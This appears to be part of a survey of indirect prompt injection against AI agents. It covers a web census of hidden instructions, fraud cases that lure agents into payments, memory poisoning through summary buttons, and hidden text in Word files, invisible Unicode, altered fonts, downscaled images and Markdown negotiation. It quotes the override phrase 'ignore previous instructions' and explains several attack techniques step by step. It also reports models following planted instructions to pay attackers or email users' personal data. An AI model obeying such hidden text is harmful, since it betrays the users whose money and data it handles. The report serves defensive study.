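| White, tiny or covered text | Kept | Kept | Kept | Usually kept |
| Alternative text | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Comments | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Metadata and structured data | Mostly dropped | Kept | Kept | Mostly dropped |
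| HTTP headers | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

Some agents work from screenshots instead, which contain only what the browser has drawn. Plain text takes the least computation to process of these forms, but it includes words that the page's styling hides, without the styling information that would show they were hidden.

### A census of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often web pages contain instructions to AI systems. They used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as www.example.com). They added results from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for connected machines and can find servers that no page links to.

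Running a machine-learning detector over so many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for known phrases. They collected phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" from research papers and industry reports, then made variants by swapping in other verbs and nouns. The final list had 3,963 phrases and matched 31,206 passages.

Many of these passages were in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, grouping similar ones, and kept those that were instructions to an AI system rather than quotations or examples. They accepted every match in an HTTP header without this check, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. They confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts.

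Only the Common Crawl data can show how common the practice is, because the researchers searched Censys and Shodan directly for the phrases. The Common Crawl data contain 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 pages in a million and one host in 87,000. These figures suggest that the practice is rare, even allowing for cases the phrases missed, although Khodayari and colleagues call it widespread. They found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites than among less popular ones. The instructions tend to stay in place: of the pages with an Internet Archive copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection.

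Most instances are copies of one another. The researchers grouped them by wording into 363 templates, of which 54 cover 95 per cent of all instances. The most common template, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Another, an instruction to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the study. A header named X-LLM appears on 1,017 hosts. These are probably the same machines, and a single operator or piece of software may be responsible for nearly all of them.

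### Where the instructions are

| Place | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| HTML elements | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% |

About 70 per cent of the instances are therefore in places that a browser never renders as part of the page. Plain-text extraction also drops nearly all of these, so a large share of the published instructions would never reach a model that reads pages this way.

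Headers account for a large share of the instances partly because of the choice of sources. *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (trackr.live, 2026) warns that the 51 per cent figure applies to the combined collection. In Common Crawl alone, headers account for 5,408 of the 12,075 instances, or 45 per cent.

The researchers loaded the pages in Chrome in January 2026 to check whether visitors could see the instructions in HTML elements. Of the 4,608 instances, 2,703 were hidden by styling and 236 were visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared since October, and 86 were on pages that would not load. The instances hidden by styling, together with those in places that browsers do not render, make up the 87 per cent that the paper counts as not visible. The other 13 per cent may not all have been visible, because the researchers could no longer check most of them.

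Low contrast with the background was the most frequent sign of hidden text (2,397 cases), followed by text beneath other elements (1,860), text outside the visible part of the window (1,802) and tiny letters (1,358). `display:none` and similar rules, perhaps the simplest method, accounted for only 281 cases.

Two of these tests may be too broad. The researchers counted text as low-contrast if its ratio was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines, but many people can read text slightly below that. The window test could also include text that a visitor would reach by scrolling. However, the hidden instances met more than three of the conditions on average, so many would still count as hidden under stricter tests.

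In Unit 42's security data, by contrast, visible text was the most common method at 37.8 per cent, followed by HTML attributes at 19.8 per cent and styling that stops text from rendering at 16.9 per cent. The headers in the census don't explain the difference, since only 8 per cent of the HTML instances that Khodayari and colleagues could classify were visible. The two groups probably collected different kinds of page. People may also overlook visible text, such as the footer of a site posing as a betting company, where Unit 42 found a passage recommending the site as the only one to trust.

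### Later counts

In October 2026, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), written for the security company Signals Corps, reported on a scan of 217 million responses in a newer edition of Common Crawl. The scan found 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 of these sites sent injection attempts. According to Human Coders News, most of the others sent headers that point to an llms.txt file, in which a site describes its contents for language models, or to a server that offers tools to agents.

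The 30 sites in Andrews's scan are not directly comparable with the thousands of header instances in the census, because the census counts every page on which an instruction occurs, and one header setting can cover a whole site. The census's Common Crawl instances written by site operators, in headers and elsewhere, came from 179 hosts among 1.2 billion addresses. That is at most 15 hosts per 100 million addresses, compared with about 14 sites per 100 million responses in Andrews's scan. The comparison is rough because the number of hosts does not rise in proportion to the number of pages, but it gives no sign of rapid growth.

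Some of the 30 are harmless. ilsoftware.it mentions a header with an instruction to reply "meow". Another header came from AgentPwn, a research project that sets traps for agents. It contained an instruction to run a command that would supposedly fix security problems, but the command downloads a legitimate tool that only looks for them. Signals Corps also checked the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

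### Who writes them and why

In the Common Crawl part of the census, site operators had put 81 per cent of the instructions on their own sites. Another 18 per cent were in material that others had supplied to platforms, such as job advertisements, and 2 per cent were in comments and forum posts.

Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each instruction from its wording. One instruction can have several purposes, so the counts add up to more than 15,387.

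| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers or endless nonsense |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No training on the page or reuse of personal details |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | A set phrase that reveals an automated reader |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Some other task in place of the user's |
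| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Praise, a citation or a top ranking |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | The developer's instructions or secret keys |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the same text often does both. One notice in their collection asks for random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains a model on the site gives all their intellectual property to the public domain. Another asks for the word "cabbage" five million times. A site owner who is angry about scraping, the automated copying of web pages, might write either one. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that crawlers and scrapers are the main targets, and that the central conflict is between people who publish material and companies that collect it automatically. (A later section covers bot detection and the use of such text to keep AI readers away.)

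Promotion is less common and more concentrated. One site claimed on 540 pages to be the authoritative source on its subject. In 48 of the instructions, job applicants ask hiring software to favour them.

Attempts at data theft make up fewer than one instance in a thousand. Another 157 contain commands to delete files or databases, or to do something similar. These could do serious damage if an agent with computer access carried them out, but some look like jokes.

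### Fraud and other malicious cases

Google also searched Common Crawl for pages containing known phrases, classified them with its Gemini model and had people check the results. It found pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away and instructions to add useful context to AI summaries. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page of text that never finishes loading. There were also attempts to steal data or delete files. These were mostly crude, and Google attributes most of them to individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking.

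Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of cases, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. If the starting number was small, a few sites could account for the whole increase.

The security company Forcepoint found more explicit attempts at fraud. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live cases, nine of them hidden. One, in an HTML comment, gave AI agents a PayPal link and the steps for completing a $5,000 payment. Another used metadata to direct agents to a donation page run through the payment company Stripe. Both could work only on an agent that could spend money and that read the page's source, because plain-text extraction would have dropped the instructions. Sewani does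 not report that any agent paid.

Unit 42's list includes the same PayPal site, so adding up the cases in these reports would count some twice. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani, however, sees a hint of organised tools in the wording that several sites share, but this is weak evidence because hundreds of sites in the census share the same request for random numbers.

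In a more carefully planned case from July 2026, the security company Zscaler found fake documentation for a Python library, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The documentation told coding agents that they could fix an error only by buying a $3 licence key, and led them through a cryptocurrency payment. Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 models, and four of them paid. SC Media reports that the attacker's account had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The payment records therefore contain no sign that the trick worked outside Zscaler's tests.

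### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Links can also contain hidden instructions. Many sites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a request already typed in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies add a second request, asking the assistant to remember them as a trusted source in future conversations. If the assistant stores this in its memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten clicking the button.

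Microsoft's researchers found about 50 such requests from 31 companies in 60 days. They looked at links in email traffic, so the figure does not show how many websites have these buttons. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one security company. Free software packages and website plug-ins make the buttons easy to add, and their makers advertise them as a way to get more mentions from AI systems.

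The button's text is easier to notice than a hidden paragraph, because it appears in the address when a user hovers over the button and again in the assistant's input box. It may also influence the model more, because it arrives as the user's own request. A hidden paragraph arrives as part of a web page, which developers can train the model to distrust. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in its Copilot assistant.

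### What keyword searches miss

The census, the Google study and the Forcepoint report all began by searching for known phrases, so they can establish only a minimum number of cases. Khodayari and colleagues say their search may miss instructions that are indirect, disguised, newly worded or in languages other than English. The scam advertisement described by Unit 42 used several such disguises, including splitting a sentence across elements and repeating the command in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. A text search also misses words inside images. Common Crawl lacks most social media and pages behind a login, and a site that sends instructions only to particular AI agents would have shown Common Crawl's crawler an ordinary page.

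The choice of search phrases also affects the results. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of their instances tell the model to abandon its current task, and suggest that defences should look for this first. But many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions", which would naturally find that kind of text. A polite request to recommend one hotel over another would not have matched. The choice of phrases may also partly explain the small number of templates.

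A language model that read every page would catch more variations, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that it could follow the instructions it is examining. A detector that looks only for instructions would also miss false claims in hidden text, such as a wrong price.

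## Word files, invisible characters, altered fonts and resized images

A Word file can hide a sentence with a single formatting attribute, much as a web page can with a style rule. The file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, most of them written in XML, a markup language that resembles HTML. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a typical Word file. The body text is in document.xml, and other files contain the styles, the settings and properties such as the author's name. Comments, footnotes, headers and footers also have their own files. Word combines all these files into the page on the screen, but an extractor may open only some of them.

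### Where a Word file can hide text

Word divides each paragraph into runs, stretches of text with the same formatting. The `vanish` attribute marks a run as hidden text, which Word doesn't display by default. The attribute is not suspicious in itself. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, found hidden text in 71 of 1,000 ordinary Word files from a research collection and national open-data portals.

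A hidden run can also change the meaning of the visible word next to it. In one of Li's test documents, the visible text is "authorized", but a hidden run just before it contains "un". All six Word extractors that Li tested join neighbouring runs without a space, so an extractor that keeps hidden text returns "unauthorized".

Whether comments and document properties reach a model depends on the extractor. Word can show comments in the margin and properties in a separate panel. Neither is part of the body text, so an extractor returns them only if it opens the files inside the document that contain them.

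Tracked changes can cause the opposite problem, in which the machine misses something the person sees. When tracking is on, Word records each insertion and deletion for someone to accept or reject later. Inserted words appear on the page, but Li found that some extractors drop them. If an editor changes a contract from "The deposit is refundable" to "The deposit is not refundable" with tracking on, a model that relies on such an extractor still reads that the deposit is refundable.

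### What common loaders keep

Liu and colleagues tested nine Word extractors on eight constructions in which the file contains something that Word's default view does not show.

| What the default view does not show | Extractors that returned it, of 9 |
|---|---|
| A run with the `vanish` attribute | 9 |
| A text box beyond the edge of the page | 6 |
| Outdated text in a field that Word refreshes from other data | 6 |
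| An alternative version of the content, kept for other software | 2 or 3, depending on the type |
| An image's alternative text | 2 |
| The address behind a link | 2 |
| A table's description | 1 |

Nearly every extractor collects body text, but fewer collect attributes and alternative versions. The choice of loader therefore matters more for Word files than for spreadsheets, where most extractors read the same cells. By default, the toolkits LangChain and LlamaIndex read Word files with docx2txt, which returned five of the eight constructions. Haystack, a similar toolkit, uses python-docx, which returned only the hidden run. The software version can matter too, as version 3.8.3 of the converter pandoc missed the text box beyond the page edge but version 3.10 returned it.

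Although python-docx returned the least hidden text, Li found that it also drops six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. In Li's sample, 56 per cent of Word files had a footer. One test document is a pump manual whose footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. A model that receives only the body text would leave that limit out of its summary.

In October 2026, Li gave three altered Word files to four chat assistants and four coding agents. The first contained a hidden claim that a company held a security certificate, the second was the pump manual, and the third had the hidden "un". The table shows how many times in ten trials each system gave the wrong reading without mentioning a discrepancy.

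| System | Hidden certificate | Limit in the footer | Hidden "un" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Antigravity | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Products from the same company differed greatly. Claude usually repeated the hidden claims, while Claude Code usually did not. Li could see how the coding agents read each file. Those that made fewer mistakes had unpacked the archive and inspected its parts instead of relying on a standard extractor. In a separate test, Li gave three current models only the extracted text, and all three gave the wrong reading every time. Li used few documents, so the table is better evidence about these files than about the products in general.

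Excel and PowerPoint files can mislead a model without hiding anything. Accountants use an Excel number format that shows figures in thousands, so a stored value of 1,000,000 can appear as $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested returned 1,000,000, and seven of the eight assistants and agents reported the larger sum in at least nine of ten trials. A PowerPoint file gives each text box a position but does not specify a reading order. Li made a slide that shows "Contractor indemnifies Client", but some extractors return "Client indemnifies Contractor" because they sort the boxes by tiny differences in vertical position or by their order in the file.

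### The 2025 study of document loaders

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) had already tested five popular loaders with Word, HTML and PDF files. The researchers applied 19 techniques in 357 scenarios and report that 74.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded. They also report high success rates against six complete systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants service. The 74.4 per cent is an average over the techniques, formats and loaders the researchers chose, so the success rate for any particular file could be different.

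The study divides its techniques into two groups, and its accompanying software, Pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, lists examples of each. Injection adds text that a person cannot see, for instance with transparent letters, zero-size letters or the `vanish` attribute. Obfuscation changes text that a person can still read, so that software no longer recognises it. Most obfuscation techniques rely on unusual characters, which also work in plain text, where there is no formatting to inspect.

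### Invisible characters and look-alike letters

Unicode includes many characters with no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 were invisible in all three, though some might be visible in other programs.

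Zero-width characters take up no space. Some of them control how neighbouring characters join, which matters in Indian scripts and in emoji made of several parts. A zero-width character inside an English word doesn't change how the word looks on screen, but it may make a search for the word fail. A series of them can also encode a message, with one character standing for 0 and another for 1.

Variation selectors are Unicode characters that set which form of the preceding character is displayed, such as one of two styles of a symbol. According to *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025), Unicode has 256 of them, and they have no visible effect on ordinary letters.

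Look-alike letters are visible, but they are not the letters they seem to be. The Latin a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic а is U+0430, although most fonts draw them identically. A person reads the same word either way, while software receives a different one. (A later section covers their use as watermarks in peer review.)

The Unicode tag block, U+E0000 to U+E007F, can carry a whole hidden sentence. It was designed for labelling text, a use that Unicode later deprecated. The block has a tag version of every ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark, whose number is the original character's number plus E0000. For example, H is U+0048, so its tag version is U+E0048. Fonts almost never include shapes for the tag versions, so a person sees nothing.

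Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) report in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* that invisible tag characters survive copying through Word, Google Docs, PDF, email and Slack. In OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet*, a test of PDF extractors with a single file, some extractors turned invisible characters into visible spaces that split words.

### Why the tokenizer passes them on

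A tokenizer works on the stored characters without drawing them, so it processes invisible characters the same way as visible ones. It matches text against a fixed vocabulary of tokens. When a character is too rare to have its own token, many tokenizers split it into the bytes that encode it, so no input is lost.

In UTF-8, the usual encoding, H is the single byte 48, and its invisible tag character is the four bytes F3 A0 81 88. The first two bytes are the same for every tag character, and the last two identify the letter. A model can therefore learn the connection between a letter and its tag character, much as it learns other regular patterns in text. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* similarly found that several tokenizers turned more than 90 per cent of variation selectors into four tokens each. This fits UTF-8, which uses four bytes for 240 of the 256 selectors.

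### How models and vendors have responded

A model can receive instructions written in tag characters without following them. In early tests by Trend Micro, a security company that sells a filter for such text, the instructions' success rate ranged from 3 per cent for Mixtral 8x7B to 87.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five later models from Anthropic and OpenAI with 30 trivia questions. Each message contained a visible question and an invisible instruction to give a different answer. When the models had no tools and no hint of hidden text, they gave only the hidden answer in at most 1.1 per cent of cases. When they could run code, the rate ranged from 0 to 11 per cent.

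The models often followed the hidden instructions only when they could run code and the prompt included a hint about the hidden characters. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions written in tag characters every time. GPT-5.2 almost never followed those, but it followed about 70 per cent of the instructions written in zero-width characters. The models could therefore decode hidden text when prompted to, but Graves considers the lower rates in the other conditions closer to what an attacker who controls only a document would face.

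Aiersilan and colleagues got a different result in July 2026. They hid a request in school assignments for the model to begin its response with a reminder about honest work and end it with a fixed code. They gave each of 13 model configurations four assignments, three times each. Six configurations never produced the code, but hosted chat models such as Claude and Gemini were among those that produced it most reliably, without any hint.

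The difference may come from what the hidden text asked for. Graves's instructions contradicted the visible question, and a model that gave both answers did not count as following them. Aiersilan and colleagues asked for a harmless addition to the model's usual answer. They also used newer models, mostly through ordinary chat interfaces. The two studies are therefore not enough to conclude that models have learned to ignore invisible text.

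Vendors' responses are harder to observe. Aiersilan and colleagues suggest that some services delete tag characters before the model receives them, but an outside observer can't distinguish this from a model that receives the characters and does not act on them. Deleting every zero-width character would damage text in Indian scripts and some emoji, so Graves recommends removing all characters in the tag block but only suspicious sequences of other zero-width characters.

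### Fonts that draw one letter for another

Web pages can also use altered fonts like those in *PDF Mirage*, because a page can tell the browser to download a font from the site. The HTML might contain the character 3 while the font draws it as an a, and a text extractor then returns 3. Unlike a PDF, a web page has no ToUnicode map that could change what the extractor returns.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, explain how this works in TrueType, a common font format. The font numbers its glyphs and finds the right one by adding an offset to the character's code:

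glyph number = character code + offset

In decimal, the code of a is 97 and the code of 3 is 51. If the offset for both is −29, the font draws a with glyph 68 and 3 with glyph 22. If someone changes the offset for 3 to +17, its code and offset also add up to 68, and every 3 looks like an a. With enough such changes, a page can show one sentence while its underlying text is another. *PhantomLint* (2025), a study of how to detect hidden prompts, reproduced the method more simply with a font that draws every character as a blank.

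Xiong and colleagues used altered fonts to hide instructions in web pages and PDFs, then asked models to read the documents. Some instructions were meant to make the model insert a company's slogan into its answer, and others to make it promote a political view.

| Format | Slogan | Political view |
|---|---|---|
| PDF | 70% | 63% |
| Web page | 47% | 20% |

Repeating the instruction or placing it near the top of the document made it more effective. GPT-4.1 was the most susceptible of the six models, at 77 per cent for slogans and 80 per cent for political views. The researchers suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable, but six models from two companies are too few to establish a trend, and all six are now old.

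In a second experiment, they connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account and gave it documents with a hidden request to email the user's personal details to an attacker. They ran 60 tests for each type of data. When the request was direct, the model sent people's names in 50 per cent of tests and their ages in 67 per cent, but never sent social security or credit card numbers. When the request resembled an innocent errand, it sent social security numbers in 20 per cent of tests and credit card numbers in 30 per cent. The paper calls the wording decisive, but its statistical analysis found a clear effect only for how sensitive the data were.

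A model receives the same characters from text in an altered font as from white text on a white background, so the font itself does not make the model more likely to obey. The success rates mostly measure how the model treats instructions in documents. With an altered font, though, the page can look full of normal text, with no tiny or transparent letters for a filter to find. None of the 60 antivirus programs the researchers tried flagged the altered fonts.

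### Images that change when they shrink

Giving a model a picture of the page avoids the tricks described so far, but services often shrink large images first, and shrinking can reveal text that was not visible at full size. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how this works.

When a service shrinks an image from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels in each direction, every block of 16 pixels becomes one. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 15. Someone who knows which pixels it keeps can control the entire small image by altering about 6 per cent of the large one. More refined methods blend several pixels. Bicubic interpolation, a common one, blends 16 but gives some more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate on those. In the Trail of Bits example, small changes to the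 dark parts of a picture made black letters appear on a red background after the picture was shrunk.

The method worked on several Google products, including the Gemini website and Google Assistant, and on the AI service Genspark. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant. Shrinking the picture revealed text that led the assistant to email the user's calendar data to an attacker. The attack also required a setting that let the assistant use its tools without asking for confirmation. Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would not have seen the hidden text.

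An attacker has to know how a service shrinks images, because each method requires a different image. Trail of Bits identified the methods by sending test patterns such as checkerboards. It recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least show users the image that the model receives. A Black Hat Europe (2025) talk on the same research extends the idea to other processing steps, such as audio conversion.

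Trail of Bits tested uploaded pictures, not page images made from documents, but the same weakness could affect a scanned page, or a photograph inside a report, if the service shrinks the page image before the model receives it. A page image can also differ from what the person saw if a different program drew it. Li describes a Word paragraph that reads "the contract is valid", with a floating text box containing the word "not". One program may place the box before "valid" and another may place it elsewhere, so the sentence's meaning can depend on which program made the image.

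## Content negotiation: one address, several formats

A split view can also arise when two programs receive different files, rather than reading the same file differently. This can happen when a web server offers several versions of a page through content negotiation. HTTP has supported this since the 1990s so that one address could serve, for example, both French and English readers.

### How a server chooses

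*HTTP Semantics*, the current standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, uses the word "resource" for whatever an address identifies. A resource can be a document or something that keeps changing, such as the weather in a particular town. The server sends a representation, which is information intended to reflect the state of the resource in some format. An HTML page and a Markdown file can represent the same price list.

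The client, which may be a browser or an AI tool, uses the Accept header to list the formats it can handle. Each entry can have a weight, q, from 0 (not acceptable) to 1 (most preferred). An entry without a weight counts as 1, and `*/*` covers any format that no more specific entry matches. The server picks a version and names its format in the Content-Type header. It does not have to follow the client's preferences. If it has nothing the client accepts, it can return an error or send what it has.

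Suppose a shop keeps its price list in both HTML and Markdown. The headers below come from *The Current State of Content Negotiation for AI Agents (Feb 2026)*, for which the monitoring company Checkly recorded what several coding agents send. OpenCode's header ranks Markdown first, while the one from OpenAI's Codex follows the usual pattern for a browser.

| | OpenCode | Browser-style header |
|---|---|---|
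| Entry that covers Markdown | `text/markdown;q=1.0` | `*/*;q=0.8` |
| Entry that covers HTML | `text/html;q=0.7` | `text/html` (weight 1) |
| What the server sends | Markdown | HTML |
| Content-Type | `text/markdown` | `text/html` |

Many servers skip the comparison of weights. The rule published in Vercel's *Making agent-friendly pages with content negotiation* returns Markdown whenever `text/markdown` occurs anywhere in the header, so a client that gave Markdown a weight of 0 would receive it anyway. The shortcut helps Claude Code, which lists Markdown, HTML and `*/*` in that order but without weights. Under the standard, that header gives Markdown and HTML equal weight, so a strict server could send either.

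### What happens when Vary is missing

A cache often sits between the client and the server, storing copies of pages so that the server doesn't have to produce them again. It may look up a stored copy by address alone unless the server gives it more information.

1. At 9:00, OpenCode requests the shop's price list. The server sends Markdown, and the cache stores a copy.
2. At 9:05, a customer's browser requests the same address. The cache finds the stored copy and sends it, so the customer gets raw Markdown, with number signs in front of the headings.

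If the customer had come first, OpenCode would have received HTML. A customer who received the wrong format would notice at once, but OpenCode's user probably wouldn't, since HTML contains the same words and just uses more tokens.

The header `Vary: Accept` prevents this. It indicates that the Accept header may have affected the server's choice, so a cache may reuse the stored copy only for a request with the same Accept value, or after checking with the server. specification.website's *Per-page Markdown source endpoints*, a guide for developers, notes that both the HTML and Markdown responses need the header. It makes caching less efficient. For example, Claude Code and OpenCode word their Accept headers differently, so a cache that compares them literally would store the same Markdown twice.

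### Current practice

*Markdown for Agents*, a February 2026 announcement from Cloudflare, introduced a feature of the same name that website owners on the company's network can switch on. When a request lists Markdown as an accepted format, Cloudflare fetches the HTML from the site's own server, converts it and sends the result. Converting the announcement itself reduced it from 16,180 tokens to 3,150, partly because Markdown marks a heading with two number signs, while HTML uses a pair of tags that often contain styling labels.

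Vercel, a web hosting company, produces its HTML and Markdown from the same content management system, and reports that one page was about 500 kilobytes in HTML and 3 in Markdown. WordPress.org began offering its documentation in Markdown in March 2026. Roots' *Some SEO Plugins Claim Markdown for AI but Ignore the Accept Header* gives the size of one page as 271,268 bytes in HTML and 44,841 in Markdown.

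Some sites publish the Markdown at a separate address, usually the page's normal address with `.md` added. According to specification.website, Anthropic and Stripe do this for their documentation. A person can open such an address in a browser, and it works for tools that never request Markdown. Roots, which makes WordPress tools, objects that a second address is not negotiation, and that a tool has to know the convention to find it. A site can help tools find the Markdown version by linking to it in the HTML with `rel="alternate"`.

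An llms.txt file is a guide to a whole site rather than another version of one page. Syracuse University's *LLMs Text File* describes it as a plain-text file at the root of a site, containing a summary, key facts and links to more detailed pages. The links can lead to Markdown versions of those pages. An llms.txt file resembles robots.txt, the older file that lists which parts of a site crawlers may visit, but it gives no permissions.

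### Which tools request Markdown

Checkly had seven coding agents fetch a test page that displays the headers it receives. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode requested Markdown, but Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf did not. By spring 2026, the agent OpenClaw also requested Markdown, according to Roots.

Few popular sites offered Markdown, either. sysdesign-wiki, a collection of engineering notes, cites a Cloudflare measurement from April 2026 in which 3.9 per cent of the 200,000 most popular domains, or about 7,800, handled Markdown negotiation correctly.

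Mohanadasan's *Cloudflare Markdown for Agents. I Tracked Every AI Request for 44 Days* reports 1,421 requests for Markdown on a personal website between 7 March and 19 April 2026, or about 32 a day. Of these, 639 were labelled as coming from the Chrome browser, 500 came from Claude, and 211 came from axios, a common programming library. Mohanadasan attributes the Chrome requests to automated retrieval systems and the Claude requests to Anthropic's infrastructure.

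Checkly's results suggest another explanation, that many of the requests may have come from individual developers using coding agents. Cursor and OpenCode identified themselves as Chrome when they requested Markdown, and Claude Code identified itself as axios. The most requested page was a guide to connecting AI tools to Google's search data, which such developers would be likely to read. The log is good evidence that tools request Markdown, but weak evidence about which ones or how many.

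### Do the versions have to say the same thing?

The HTTP standard does not define how similar two representations of a resource must be. Each should reflect the state of the resource, but Fielding and colleagues note that HTTP operates without information about what a resource means. Whether its representations are the same is "determined entirely by whatever entity or algorithm selects or generates those responses". A server could send a price as €1,200 in HTML and €12,000 in Markdown without breaking any rule that a client or cache could check.

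A stricter rule would be hard to write because negotiation also covers languages, and a translation doesn't match its original word for word. A Markdown version that leaves out menus also deliberately differs from the HTML. Liu and Ming's test for PDF extraction is more practical. It considers only material claims and omissions that would affect the reader's task, so a version could leave out a menu but not the statement "prices exclude tax".

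The standard doesn't clearly separate negotiation from cloaking either. It allows a server to choose a representation by the client's network address or user agent as well as by the Accept header. In practice an Accept header can itself reveal an AI reader, because ordinary browsers do not ask for Markdown. What makes the difference is whether the content has materially changed, not which clue the server used. (The next section covers servers that change it deliberately.)

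### Who answers for a converted page

With Cloudflare's feature, Cloudflare writes the Markdown version of a page that someone else wrote. HTTP's rules for intermediaries depend on whom they work for. An employer might send its staff's browsing through a proxy that removes malware or compresses images. Because the proxy works for the reader's organisation, the standard treats the changes as wanted by that organisation. The proxy must still leave the content unchanged if the site has sent a `no-transform` instruction, and it can mark an altered page with status code 203.

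Cloudflare acts for the site as what the HTTP standard calls a gateway. To a client, a gateway is the site's server, and it must meet the same requirements. Under HTTP, the Markdown is therefore the site's own response, even if nobody at the site has read it. The example response in Cloudflare's current documentation has status 200, the ordinary code for success, and none of its headers discloses the conversion.

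It seems reasonable to hold site owners responsible when they have switched the feature on, but harder to justify when their host did it for them. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, has enabled Cloudflare's conversion on every documentation domain it hosts, with no action needed from authors (*Markdown for AI agents*). Someone who maintains a manual there may not know that a Markdown version exists, let alone have checked it.

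Document360 found that Cloudflare's conversion left in the labels of search and feedback buttons and mishandled interactive parts of pages. Document360 sells documentation software, so it has an interest in the comparison.

### What the conversion keeps and drops

A converter could remove hidden text only if it worked out what the page's styling hides. Cloudflare's *How it works* lists the steps of its HTML conversion, and none of them checks whether text is visible. The converter discards scripts, style sheets, and page headers and footers, and keeps most of what remains. White text on a white background would presumably become an ordinary Markdown paragraph.

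Cloudflare also adds text that browsers do not display on the page. It puts the page's metadata description at the top of the Markdown file and any JSON-LD structured data at the end. Some of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in these places would therefore reach a model through the Markdown version but not through plain text.

Dropping footers causes the opposite problem. A footer often contains only links and a copyright notice, but a shop may also use it for the note about tax. A model that received the Markdown would then miss a note that customers see.

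Scripts also cause differences between the formats. Cloudflare converts the HTML that the site's server sends, so the Markdown, like the text from Anthropic's fetching tool, lacks anything that a script loads in the browser. Cloudflare offers a separate service that renders such pages in a browser first. Vercel's method avoids the problem for text in its content management system, because the Markdown doesn't depend on the HTML.

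Markdown can hide text even without a conversion. GitHub does not show human readers the HTML comments in a Markdown file, but a coding agent may receive the raw file, which includes them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub and found hidden text in 4.9 million of them (3.4 per cent). This hidden text does not necessarily contain instructions.

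### How the versions drift apart

If people maintain the Markdown separately, they may correct a price in the HTML and forget to change it in the Markdown. The site specification.website lists this among common mistakes and recommends generating both versions from the same source at the same time. Vercel refreshes both when the source text changes.

Automatic conversion prevents most, but not all, of this drift. With `Vary: Accept`, a cache stores the two versions separately, and Cloudflare's example response allows it to keep a copy for an hour. If the cache stores the shop's Markdown at 10:00 and the price changes at 10:30, a customer who loads a fresh page at 10:31 sees the new price, while an AI tool can receive the old one until 11:00.

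A tool also can't check whether its Markdown is still current without downloading the page again. Normally a server labels each version of a page with a date or a code, which the client can send back later to check whether the page has changed. Cloudflare removes these labels from converted pages because it can't support such checks for them.

Very little of this is visible to an ordinary user. The browser shows the same address whichever version the AI tool received, and the tool may show only its answer. A technically skilled user can look for a Vary header that names Accept, which means that other versions may exist, and then request the Markdown with a command-line program. (A later section covers comparing versions as a defence.)

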